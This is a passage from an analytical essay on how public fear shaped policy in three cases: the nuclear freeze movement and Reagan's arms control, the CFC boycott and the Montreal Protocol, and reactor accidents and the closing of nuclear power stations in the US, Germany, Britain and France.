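American policy first shifted before the freeze campaign was a national force, in response to protests in Europe. NATO planned to install American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles, and enormous crowds were protesting the plan. On November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which neither side would have any missiles of this kind in Europe. He later wrote that the idea "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". One American arms control official told Wittner that the administration made the offer because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Other officials denied that, but all of them connected the proposal to antinuclear feeling, according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*.

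The freeze campaign more plausibly influenced the events of spring 1982. In March, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution. On April 17, Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters that he was with them. In May, the administration turned to talks on long-range weapons. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that Reagan's officials had meant to modernize the arsenal before starting such talks, and that the freeze made them start sooner. During the debate, an analyst had warned in The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control* that the movement could push the White House into talks "much sooner than it would prefer". That warning makes it harder to dismiss Knopf's account as hindsight.

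Private records support it too. Cortright, reviewing a 2022 history by Henry Maar, describes White House memos about the "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment". Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials assigned to counter the freeze and told each member to make at least four public appearances within 30 days. Officials clearly took the movement seriously, but at first they mostly responded by fighting it. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign, a claim the FBI's own report did not support.

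The movement had its strongest influence on policy through Congress, because Reagan needed money for the MX, a new long-range missile that carried ten warheads. In December 1982 Congress refused to fund its production. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation before. Congress eventually paid for 50 of the missiles instead of 200, and even for those it required a more serious effort at arms control. McFarlane, an official who had fought the movement, told Wittner that the administration needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get its appropriations. His account is specific, but he gave it in a 1999 interview, long after the events. The MX also had other problems, including a separate campaign against it and a plan to move the missiles around Utah and Nevada.

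Despite the protests, the missiles began to arrive in Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. That fall Reagan told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might offer the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, the elimination of all nuclear weapons. On January 16, 1984, Reagan said in a conciliatory speech that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war and that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". His campaign strategist considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in that year's election. But Jack Matlock, who drafted most of the speech, said that it was a serious message to Soviet leaders.

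Little came of the speech until Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November and in Reykjavik in October 1986. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to negotiate on the European missiles separately from other disputes, and in December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By then the freeze campaign had shrunk and merged with SANE, and news coverage of it had been falling since 1983.

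### Rival explanations

At least four other explanations compete with the movement for credit. Each implies something about the record that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | American policy softens when protest peaks, before anything changes in Moscow | Reagan softened his language and turned to long-range arms talks in spring 1982 |
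| Gorbachev | No treaty until Moscow has a new leader, then fast progress | No treaty before 1985; the INF Treaty within three years of Gorbachev's arrival |
| Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons | Reagan pushes for disarmament against his own advisers, even with no election left to win | He nearly agreed to abolition at Reykjavik, two years after his last election |
| The military buildup | Soviet leaders give way because new American weapons are in place | They refused the zero option in 1981 and accepted similar terms after the missiles arrived |
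| Able Archer | American leaders suddenly start to worry, in November 1983, that Moscow fears an attack | Reagan wrote about Soviet fears that month, but had decided to negotiate earlier |

Able Archer was a NATO exercise in early November 1983, which Soviet commanders may have suspected was cover for a real attack. On November 18 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to reassure them. The entry fits the theory that the exercise pushed him toward negotiation, but it doesn't mention the exercise, and Reagan had a briefing on the American nuclear war plan the same day. Matlock also recalled that officials recruited him to the White House staff some months before the January speech because the president had decided it was time to negotiate. The exercise may have added urgency to a policy that was already changing, but it came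 too late to explain anything that happened in 1982.

Supporters of the buildup have a better case than Wittner allows. In 1981 the United States was asking the Soviet Union to remove 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to install American missiles that did not yet exist. By 1987 the American missiles were in place, so Moscow had something to gain from a trade. Wittner points out that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders have denied that American strength overawed them, but politicians seldom admit that they backed down. The buildup explains much less about long-range weapons. Shultz recalled that the United States "could not keep pace" in those weapons because of the political climate, and this weakness made him keener on a deal.

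Reagan sincerely hated nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* describes how close he and Gorbachev came at Reykjavik to agreeing to eliminate them, which no adviser or pollster was asking Reagan to do. His hatred of the weapons does not explain why he filled his administration with opponents of arms control in 1981. Knopf suggests that the freeze helped draw out a feeling Reagan already had, which is plausible but hard to test.

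Gorbachev best explains why the treaty came when it did, but Wittner argues that the peace movement had converted Gorbachev, who met its leaders and took their advice. The best evidence for this comes from notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings in February 1987. Gorbachev told his colleagues that separating the missile talks from other issues would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Unlike the American interviews, these notes record a private discussion at the time of the decision. Even so, leaders sometimes cite public opinion to persuade colleagues to accept a policy that they want for other reasons, such as saving money. Worldwide opinion in 1987 also meant Western Europeans at least as much as American freeze supporters. The treaty removed the missiles that European crowds had marched against, so the American movement's share of the credit is probably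 larger for the MX and the talks on long-range weapons.

### Was "Star Wars" an answer to the freeze?

On March 23, 1983, Reagan announced a research program to develop defenses that could shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The government named it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it Star Wars. If the program was partly a response to the freeze movement, public fear helped produce a policy the movement opposed.

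The timing of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative speech is consistent with the freeze movement having influenced it. He spoke four months after the freeze won its referendums and three months after Congress refused to pay for the MX missile, while the House was considering the freeze resolution. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* describes a White House group, then about a year old, that existed to counter the movement. Reagan also borrowed the movement's moral complaint that it was wrong to keep the peace by threatening to kill millions of people, but he offered a different remedy.

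But Reagan had been interested in missile defense since at least 1979, before Forsberg wrote the "Call". Voters were not demanding it either. In the 1980s about three-quarters of Americans wrongly believed that the country already had a fairly effective defense against nuclear attack. The freeze therefore probably affected the timing and presentation of Reagan's announcement more than the idea itself. Showing a greater influence would require a document from before the speech in which officials recommend missile defense as a way to weaken the freeze. Reagan's own fear is more directly linked to SDI. Overpeck, drawing on the president's memoirs, reports that Reagan ordered faster work on SDI after seeing *The Day After* and learning that some military officers thought a nuclear war was winnable.

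SDI hurt the movement in two ways. It gave frightened voters another answer to the danger, and *The Other Eighties*, a history of the decade, describes the campaign as "faltering badly" after SDI arrived. It also stood in the way of disarmament. Reagan refused to accept Gorbachev's limits on SDI at Reykjavik, and the deal to abolish nuclear weapons collapsed. The missile treaty became possible only when Gorbachev stopped tying it to SDI. Admirers of SDI argue that fear of it led the Soviet Union to negotiate in the first place. If they are right, the program both encouraged the talks and limited what they could achieve, so it is hard to say whether any influence public fear had on the program did more good or harm.

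### How much credit the movement deserves

Wittner gives the movement the most credit. He argues that it "boxed in" Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, both directly and through Congress, the European allies and Gorbachev, and that it had achieved its aims by the early 1990s. Bush said in 1992 that his side had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked. He was wrong about the first point, because Reagan's officials plainly did not ignore the freeze. But Wittner counts almost any later arms reduction as a success for the movement, including those that followed the end of the Cold War. Peterson (2011) makes a similar criticism in *Peace through strength*, and adds that former members have written much of the movement's history, while historians of Reagan have largely ignored the threat it posed to him.

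Knopf, who joined the protests as a student, makes a narrower claim. Protest can put arms control on the agenda, bring talks forward and help a president get a treaty through the Senate, but it has little influence over the content of negotiations once they are under way. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, tested the claim about the agenda statistically across the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on long-range weapons. The Cold War contained only a few waves of protest, so the argument also depends on the case studies. Still, Knopf's claim fits the dates best. The zero option is also consistent with this claim. An American official joked to a European campaigner that the administration had taken the idea from protesters' banners, but the administration adopted it before the talks began.

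Meyer is harder to place between them. He writes that the outcome was "both less and more" than most activists had imagined, since they never got a freeze but did see large cuts. In *Froze and Reversed the Arms Race, June 12 anniversary*, Meyer (2022) insists that no single demonstration or lawsuit achieves such results, only an accumulation of efforts. That is sensible but difficult to disprove. He goes further than Knopf in suggesting that the arms agreements made room for the reforms that ended the Cold War, which would make the freeze movement a distant cause of the collapse of Soviet power in Eastern Europe. But each step had other causes, and the economic and political crisis in the Soviet bloc was surely a larger one.

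### Fewer missiles and fewer warheads

During the movement's peak years the number of warheads hardly fell. The United States had about 24,000 in 1980 and still had more than 23,000 in 1987, as new weapons replaced old ones. Outside researchers estimate that the Soviet stockpile grew from about 30,000 to a peak of about 40,000 in 1986. The National Interest's *In 1983, Nearly 100 Million American's Witnessed What a Nuclear War Would* credits the INF Treaty with the destruction of more than 2,500 nuclear weapons. Strictly, the treaty required the two countries to destroy missiles and launchers, and let them keep the warheads. Even if they had scrapped one warhead for every missile, the total would have fallen by only about 4%:

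2,500 ÷ 63,000 ≈ 0.04

The deep cuts came later, after the revolutions in Eastern Europe and the breakup of the Soviet Union had removed most of the reasons for having so many warheads. The American stockpile fell from about 21,000 in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons grew out of talks that began in 1982, so the movement may have helped prepare the way for some of these reductions. But the two governments would probably have made large cuts after the Cold War anyway.

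The INF Treaty may have reduced the chance of war more than one would infer from the 4% figure. Pershing II missiles could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, which left Soviet leaders very little time to check whether a warning was false. Removing the missiles made a mistaken launch less likely, at least in principle, but no one knows how likely one had been. The protection was not permanent, because the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned.

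## Aerosol sprays, the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

The last step of the causal chain, from policy to lower risk, is easiest to check for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Scientists measure the ozone layer every day, and they can also measure the harmful chemicals in the air and simulate what those chemicals would have done without controls. The chance of a nuclear war can't be measured this way, so researchers have to infer a small probability from the years without one. It is harder to establish how much the public contributed to the treaty. Americans turned against spray cans in the mid-1970s, but governments agreed on the treaty a decade later, when far fewer people were paying attention.

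### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, which the chemical company DuPont sold as Freon. They do not burn or poison people, and they were cheap to make, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometers above the surface, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃):

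Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Some CFCs last more than a century and winds spread them around the planet, so CFCs from hair spray used in Ohio also thin the ozone over India. No country could protect its people unless other countries gave up CFCs too.

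### The aerosol boycott

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in the journal Nature in June 1974 and called for a boycott of CFC sprays. Congress held hearings before the end of the year. In November the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on the sprays. ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reported a Harvard prediction that the world could lose 10% of its ozone within 15 years. Even in a television comedy, *All in the Family*, a character picked up his wife's hair spray and called it a killer. By June 1975 the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) had published a report recommending that regulators start work on restrictions.

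Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, describe a consumer boycott so successful that replacements were in use before any government restricted sales. Several of them worked on the treaty for decades and have reason to tell an encouraging story, but official figures support their account of the timing. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), fluorocarbon emissions from American aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, the year before the ban took effect.

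It is less clear how much of the drop came from shoppers, because the sales figures don't separate the effect of customers refusing to buy from that of manufacturers preparing for a ban. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other companies followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) says this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and attributes the falling demand to consumer pressure. Johnson Wax, now called SC Johnson, says that its chief executive found the evidence convincing and acted despite advice not to give in to "emotion". Companies could also see regulation coming. Oregon banned CFC sprays, New York required labels, and in 1977 federal agencies announced a phaseout. The Consumer Product Safety Commission described the accompanying warning labels as a way to encourage voluntary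 cutbacks.

Switching from CFC sprays was easy. Worried shoppers could buy pump sprays, and manufacturers could fill cans with other gases. When the agencies ordered the phaseout in March 1978, they limited it to "non-essential" sprays and exempted products such as medical inhalers. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that these rules cost businesses and consumers little or nothing. DuPont had fought them anyway, warning that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. But it had also promised to withdraw the products if research showed that they harmed ozone. Its representative repeated this pledge to Nevada legislators (Nevada Assembly, *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes*, 1975).

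### A decade of little attention

After the ban, most Americans assumed that the government had solved the problem. *The New Yorker*'s Paul Brodeur wrote that public concern "virtually disappeared", in a passage quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*. Something similar had happened after the 1963 test ban. Pielke, drawing on a United Nations history, reports that newspapers ran very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, when governments built much of the framework for the treaty.

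In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its rules from aerosols to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to oppose the plan. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, which weakened the scientific case for the rules. The Reagan administration was unsympathetic, and the EPA did not adopt the proposal. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, which would have been too expensive to compete with CFCs.

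Sweden, Canada and a few other countries restricted sprays, but Resources for the Future's *Spray Cans and Ozone Depletion* noted that most countries had not tried to. Andersen and colleagues show that world emissions of ozone-depleting substances grew steadily until 1975, stayed level until 1984, and then rose fast until 1987. Refrigeration, car air conditioning, foams and electronics had replaced spray cans as sources of emissions. The boycott and the bans therefore prevented growth in emissions for roughly ten years, which probably kept a great deal of chlorine out of the stratosphere, but emissions never fell far.

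The alarm of the 1970s also had two lasting effects. First, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 so that EPA could regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. NRDC sued the agency in 1984 to make it use that power. Second, the collapse of the American aerosol market left DuPont with more factory capacity than it needed, and its CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. By 1986 the CFCs that DuPont was defending earned it little.

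### The ozone hole and the treaty

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, explains in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect on ozone. When chlorine then passed a threshold of about two parts per billion, the ozone collapsed.

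Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, because the image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend never could. Benedick recalls that environmental groups generally avoided apocalyptic language, but in 1986 David Doniger of NRDC warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Even so, the public was only moderately worried. In a US poll from the winter of 1987–88, fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern about ozone, which ranked 14th out of 28 environmental problems, behind contaminated tap water. Pielke takes this as compelling evidence that an issue need not be a top public priority for governments to act. The poll came a few months after countries signed the Protocol, when some people may have thought the matter settled, but ozone is unlikely to have ranked near the top shortly before.

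DuPont changed its position in 1986. That June, two of its scientists fed the latest production figures into atmospheric models and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The Alliance announced in September that it would accept international limits, and DuPont followed. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this the critical moment of the controversy and give commercial reasons for it. One of DuPont's managers and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were coming unless industry acted first, and a treaty would also bind foreign competitors. DuPont also expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, at better profit margins. Customers could afford that, because CFCs were only a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator.

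European producers were much less willing, and the European Community led the opposition in the talks. Company executives sat on official delegations, and Benedick's team found a Community instruction drafted on letterhead from Atochem, a French CFC producer. In 1987 opponents inside the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed. One of their arguments was that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Ridicule from Congress, scientists, the press and the public eventually led Reagan to confirm that he wanted strong controls.

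That episode is the best evidence that American opinion influenced the treaty. It suggests that the public mattered mainly by making it embarrassing to back down. But Benedick names the public as only one source of the backlash, and he gave this account 18 years later, about events in which his own job had been at stake.

On September 16, 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

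### Concern compared with the other causes

American regulators tried to restrict CFCs three times in ten years, and failed once. The conditions differed each time.

| | Aerosol ban, 1978 | EPA plan for other uses, 1980 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | High | Low | Moderate, revived by the ozone hole |
| Science | National Academy warned of serious damage | Loss estimates soon fell | Large international assessment; ozone hole still unexplained |
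| Substitutes | Already on sale | Too toxic or too expensive | Industry said within five years |
| DuPont | Opposed | Opposed | In favor of limits |
| Result | Ban | No new rules | 50% cut |

Regulation succeeded twice, when affordable substitutes were available or in sight, and failed once, when they were not. Industry support cannot have been essential, since the aerosol ban passed without it. Public attention also tracked these outcomes, though loosely. Three attempts are too few to separate causes that changed together, but it is hard to imagine governments giving up refrigeration to protect the ozone layer, however worried people were.

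Regulation depended on substitutes but also helped produce them. Pielke notes that DuPont identified the leading replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, but didn't develop it until a treaty offered the prospect of a market. So "cheap substitutes" in 1987 meant chemicals that companies knew how to make, at a price their customers could afford once those customers' competitors had to pay it too. Benedick adds that after the signing, solutions arrived sooner and cost considerably less than anyone had predicted. AT&T, for example, began cleaning circuit boards with a product derived from citrus fruit.

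Benedick calls science the indispensable element. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also gives much of the credit to authoritative scientific assessments, which narrowed what governments could plausibly dispute. The assessment that DuPont's scientists drew on in 1986 involved about 150 researchers from several countries and ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Its influence on the company's decision is better documented than the influence of any poll or protest.

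Signing the protocol was also in the United States' own interest. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports EPA's estimate that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone would have been worth more than $1 trillion. The president's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the administration's internal dispute. A government that trusted these numbers had enough reason to sign without any pressure from voters.

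The strongest reason to doubt that public concern was necessary is that countries with little of it also joined the treaty. Benedick writes that most governments and peoples were "unaware or indifferent", and an Indian diplomat told him, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Yet more than 100 countries ratified the treaty within six years of the start of talks, and every country has now ratified it. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and members later created a fund to help poorer countries switch away from them. In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Public concern in a few rich countries may have helped to start the process, but trade restrictions and funding brought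 in most of the other countries.

### What happened to the ozone

The 1987 terms were too weak. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that the ozone layer had thinned over North America, Europe and much of Asia. Scientists also concluded that the Antarctic loss would be permanent if chlorine stayed at its existing level. Governments repeatedly tightened the treaty, expanding it from 8 controlled chemicals to more than 90 and replacing the 50% cut with a complete phaseout. The Ozone Secretariat puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances so far at 99.5%.

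The atmosphere responds slowly because the old chemicals last so long. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports that their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The hole itself varies more from year to year. In 2025 it was among the weakest since the early 1990s. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributed to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. A scientist on the NASA team estimated that with the chemical levels of 2000, the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10% to 20%.

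The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year. Recovery may come later than 2066, because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Governments assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that, together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade.

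### The world without a treaty

Falling chlorine levels show that the treaty changed the atmosphere. To estimate how much harm it prevented, researchers use "world avoided" models, which simulate the atmosphere as it would have been without controls. They first check that a model of the stratosphere's chemistry, sunlight and winds reproduces measured ozone levels when given real emissions. They then run the same model with emissions that keep growing. The difference between the two runs is an estimate of what the controls achieved.

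In the best-known simulation, which Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published in 2009, production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation more than doubled in the northern midlatitudes in summer. Ozone loss on that scale could plausibly harm a large share of humanity, so it counts as a catastrophic risk, unlike fallout from nuclear tests. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and Andersen and colleagues cite estimates that the treaty will have prevented 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century.

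Researchers can model at least the physical part of the counterfactual for ozone, because chlorine destroys ozone at the same rate whatever people believe about it. Nobody can build such a model for nuclear war, because no equations describe how a crisis would have gone under different leaders.

The human part is still guesswork. Growth of 3% a year would have multiplied production about tenfold between 1987 and 2065:

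1.03⁷⁸ ≈ 10

Governments are unlikely to have allowed this growth to continue while ozone vanished and skin cancer spread. The United States had good reason to act alone, and other countries would probably have followed, later and less completely. The 67% loss is therefore better treated as an estimate of what unchecked growth would have done than as the most likely outcome without the Montreal Protocol. It would be more realistic to compare the Protocol with a treaty ten years later, which would show a smaller but still large benefit.

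The models also provide little evidence about the public's contribution, because they remove every control at once. Andersen and colleagues come closer to measuring it by comparing actual emissions with an estimate of emissions if Molina and Rowland had never issued their warning. But that comparison removes the research and the early bans along with the boycott. Isolating the effect of worried shoppers would require knowing what Johnson Wax, Congress and DuPont would have done with the same science and an indifferent public.

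## Reactor accidents and the closing of nuclear power stations

Shoppers who gave up CFC sprays in the 1970s could switch to harmless pump bottles, but a country that gives up nuclear power still needs the electricity, and much of the replacement has come from coal and gas. Pollution from coal kills people every year, while reactors kill people mainly in serious accidents. Closing reactors because voters fear an accident can therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. The closures are a good test of whether a policy that follows public fear reduces total harm, because economists have measured their effects in some detail. However, neither an accident at one power station nor the pollution from one country's coal would be a global catastrophe.

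### Three accidents and the reaction to them

On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and it probably killed nobody. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the World Health Organization later projected between 4,000 and 9,000 eventual deaths from cancer. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, cite projections of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate that the evacuation killed 1,232 people.

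In the 1970s, most American polls found that more people supported new reactors than opposed them, but by the early 1980s they found the reverse. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels 1988) compared two small surveys from just before and just after the accident. People surveyed afterward dreaded nuclear power more and felt they understood the risk better, but they rated its severity lower, perhaps because the accident was less bad than the one people had imagined.

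The evidence on Fukushima is better. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2015) used surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain that interview the same households every year. After the accident, Germans became more worried about the environment, and more of them described themselves as very averse to risk. Support for the Green party rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people who lived near reactors. In the United States, Gallup found that 57% favored nuclear power days before the accident, and the same share did a year later. People in all four countries had watched the same explosions on television, so the news alone can't explain why Germans reacted so strongly.

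### Why reactors frighten people more than their death toll would suggest

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent much of the 1970s studying why the public and experts disagree about risk. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked three groups of ordinary Americans and a group of risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest, ahead of handguns and cars. Members of a business club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th.

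The experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the other groups. Those groups did not believe that reactors killed many people in an ordinary year. But when the researchers asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000.

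The researchers also asked people to rate each activity on nine qualities, such as whether people choose the risk, how familiar it is and how much they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale for every undesirable quality. A statistical analysis reduced the nine qualities to two factors, which Slovic later called "dread" and "unknown risk", and dread was the more important. Ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, combined with people's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk ratings.

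Deciding who was right is a harder problem than the small samples. Slovic and colleagues compared the public's estimates with an official 1975 study, which estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of 2 million to one against it in a given year. The study also included an estimate of tens of thousands of later cancers, so an answer of 10,000 was not foolish. Answers of 100,000 or more look too high even after Chernobyl. It was also reasonable for people to care about the worst case as well as the average year, as anyone who worries about catastrophic risk does.

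Some of the dread comes from the word "nuclear". Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes an experiment in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its risk figures, without knowing which technology it was. The bomb probably accounts for part of this, though Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, notes that people in the 1950s were meant to see reactors as the hopeful side of the technology.

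### Did fear stop American reactor building?

US utilities were already canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although many Americans believe the accident ended reactor construction in the country. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, adds that utilities placed their last order of that era in 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

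Utilities had overestimated how much electricity Americans would want. Demand grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s, and companies ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth fell to about 3%. Utilities normally try to keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or higher through 1984. Interest rates peaked at around 20% at about the time of the Three Mile Island accident, which was ruinous for projects that took years to earn anything. Some builders had also started work with as little as 10% of the design finished.

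But fear could have stopped reactors by making them expensive. Opponents had been active for years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and stricter safety rules and longer construction times raised costs. Devanney doubts this explanation in *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear*, despite its title, because nuclear power had become uneconomic by 1975, when protest against it was only beginning. Koomey points out that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no similar accident. Those countries also had protesters and safety rules, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the accident as the main cause than against public concern.

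Fear clearly mattered in some places. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham power station for about $6 billion but never ran it commercially, because the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The accident also delayed reactors that were already under construction. Koomey accepts this but concludes that the other causes together did more to prevent new orders.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, which utilities had stopped pursuing well before the accident. Their estimate therefore does not measure the harm done by fear, though it may be a fair guide to what a much larger nuclear industry could have achieved.

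### Germany's reversal

In Germany the link between fear and policy is much clearer, but the country decided to give up nuclear power before Fukushima. A movement against reactors had grown since the 1970s, when protesters occupied a reactor building site at Wyhl, in Baden-Württemberg. In 1998 the Green party entered the national government with the Social Democrats. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated a phase-out that would close the last one by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's center-right government extended the reactors' lives, some into the 2030s.

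The extension lasted only a few months. On March 14, 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended it, and the government then took eight older reactors offline. In the following weeks about 250,000 people protested across the country. On March 27 Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed since 1953, held a state election. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24% and went on to lead a German state government for the first time. Voters were also angry about a costly new railway station in Stuttgart, so nuclear power only partly explains the result. By the end of May the national government had decided to close the eight reactors permanently and the other nine by 2022.

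The election came too late to cause the suspension, but the government knew it was approaching. According to leaked minutes from March 14, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told business leaders that the approaching state elections were putting pressure on politicians and that decisions were therefore not always rational. The business federation that wrote the minutes said they misreported him. If they are accurate, they are close to direct proof that the elections influenced the decision. A technical explanation fits the evidence poorly, because an official safety commission reported in May that German reactors were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. The economics of the reactors had not changed either. Merkel, a physicist by training, said that an accident in a country as advanced as Japan had changed her mind about the risk, so even her explanation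 did not rest on a newly discovered fault.

Germany might not have kept its reactors into the 2030s even without the Fukushima accident. The Greens and Social Democrats opposed the extension of reactor lifetimes and might have repealed it after their next election victory. If so, the accident hastened the closure of eight old reactors, and the others would have closed at roughly the same time anyway. Most of the others did close on schedule, but the government kept the last three open for a few extra months after Russia cut gas supplies, until April 15, 2023.

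Britain continued with its plans for new reactors after the Fukushima accident. The government asked its chief nuclear inspector to review the accident, and he found no reason to restrict British power stations. It kept its list of possible sites for new reactors, and in 2016 it approved a new power station at Hinkley Point. British support for nuclear power fell after Fukushima but recovered fairly quickly. The Greens held only one seat in Parliament, so ministers had little to fear from them.

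In France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, the Socialists promised the Greens before the 2012 election to cut that share to 50 percent by 2025. France closed one power station, in 2020, and then dropped the target. Three countries are too few to show why the outcomes differed, but the presence of an antinuclear party that could take office seems to have mattered more than the accident.

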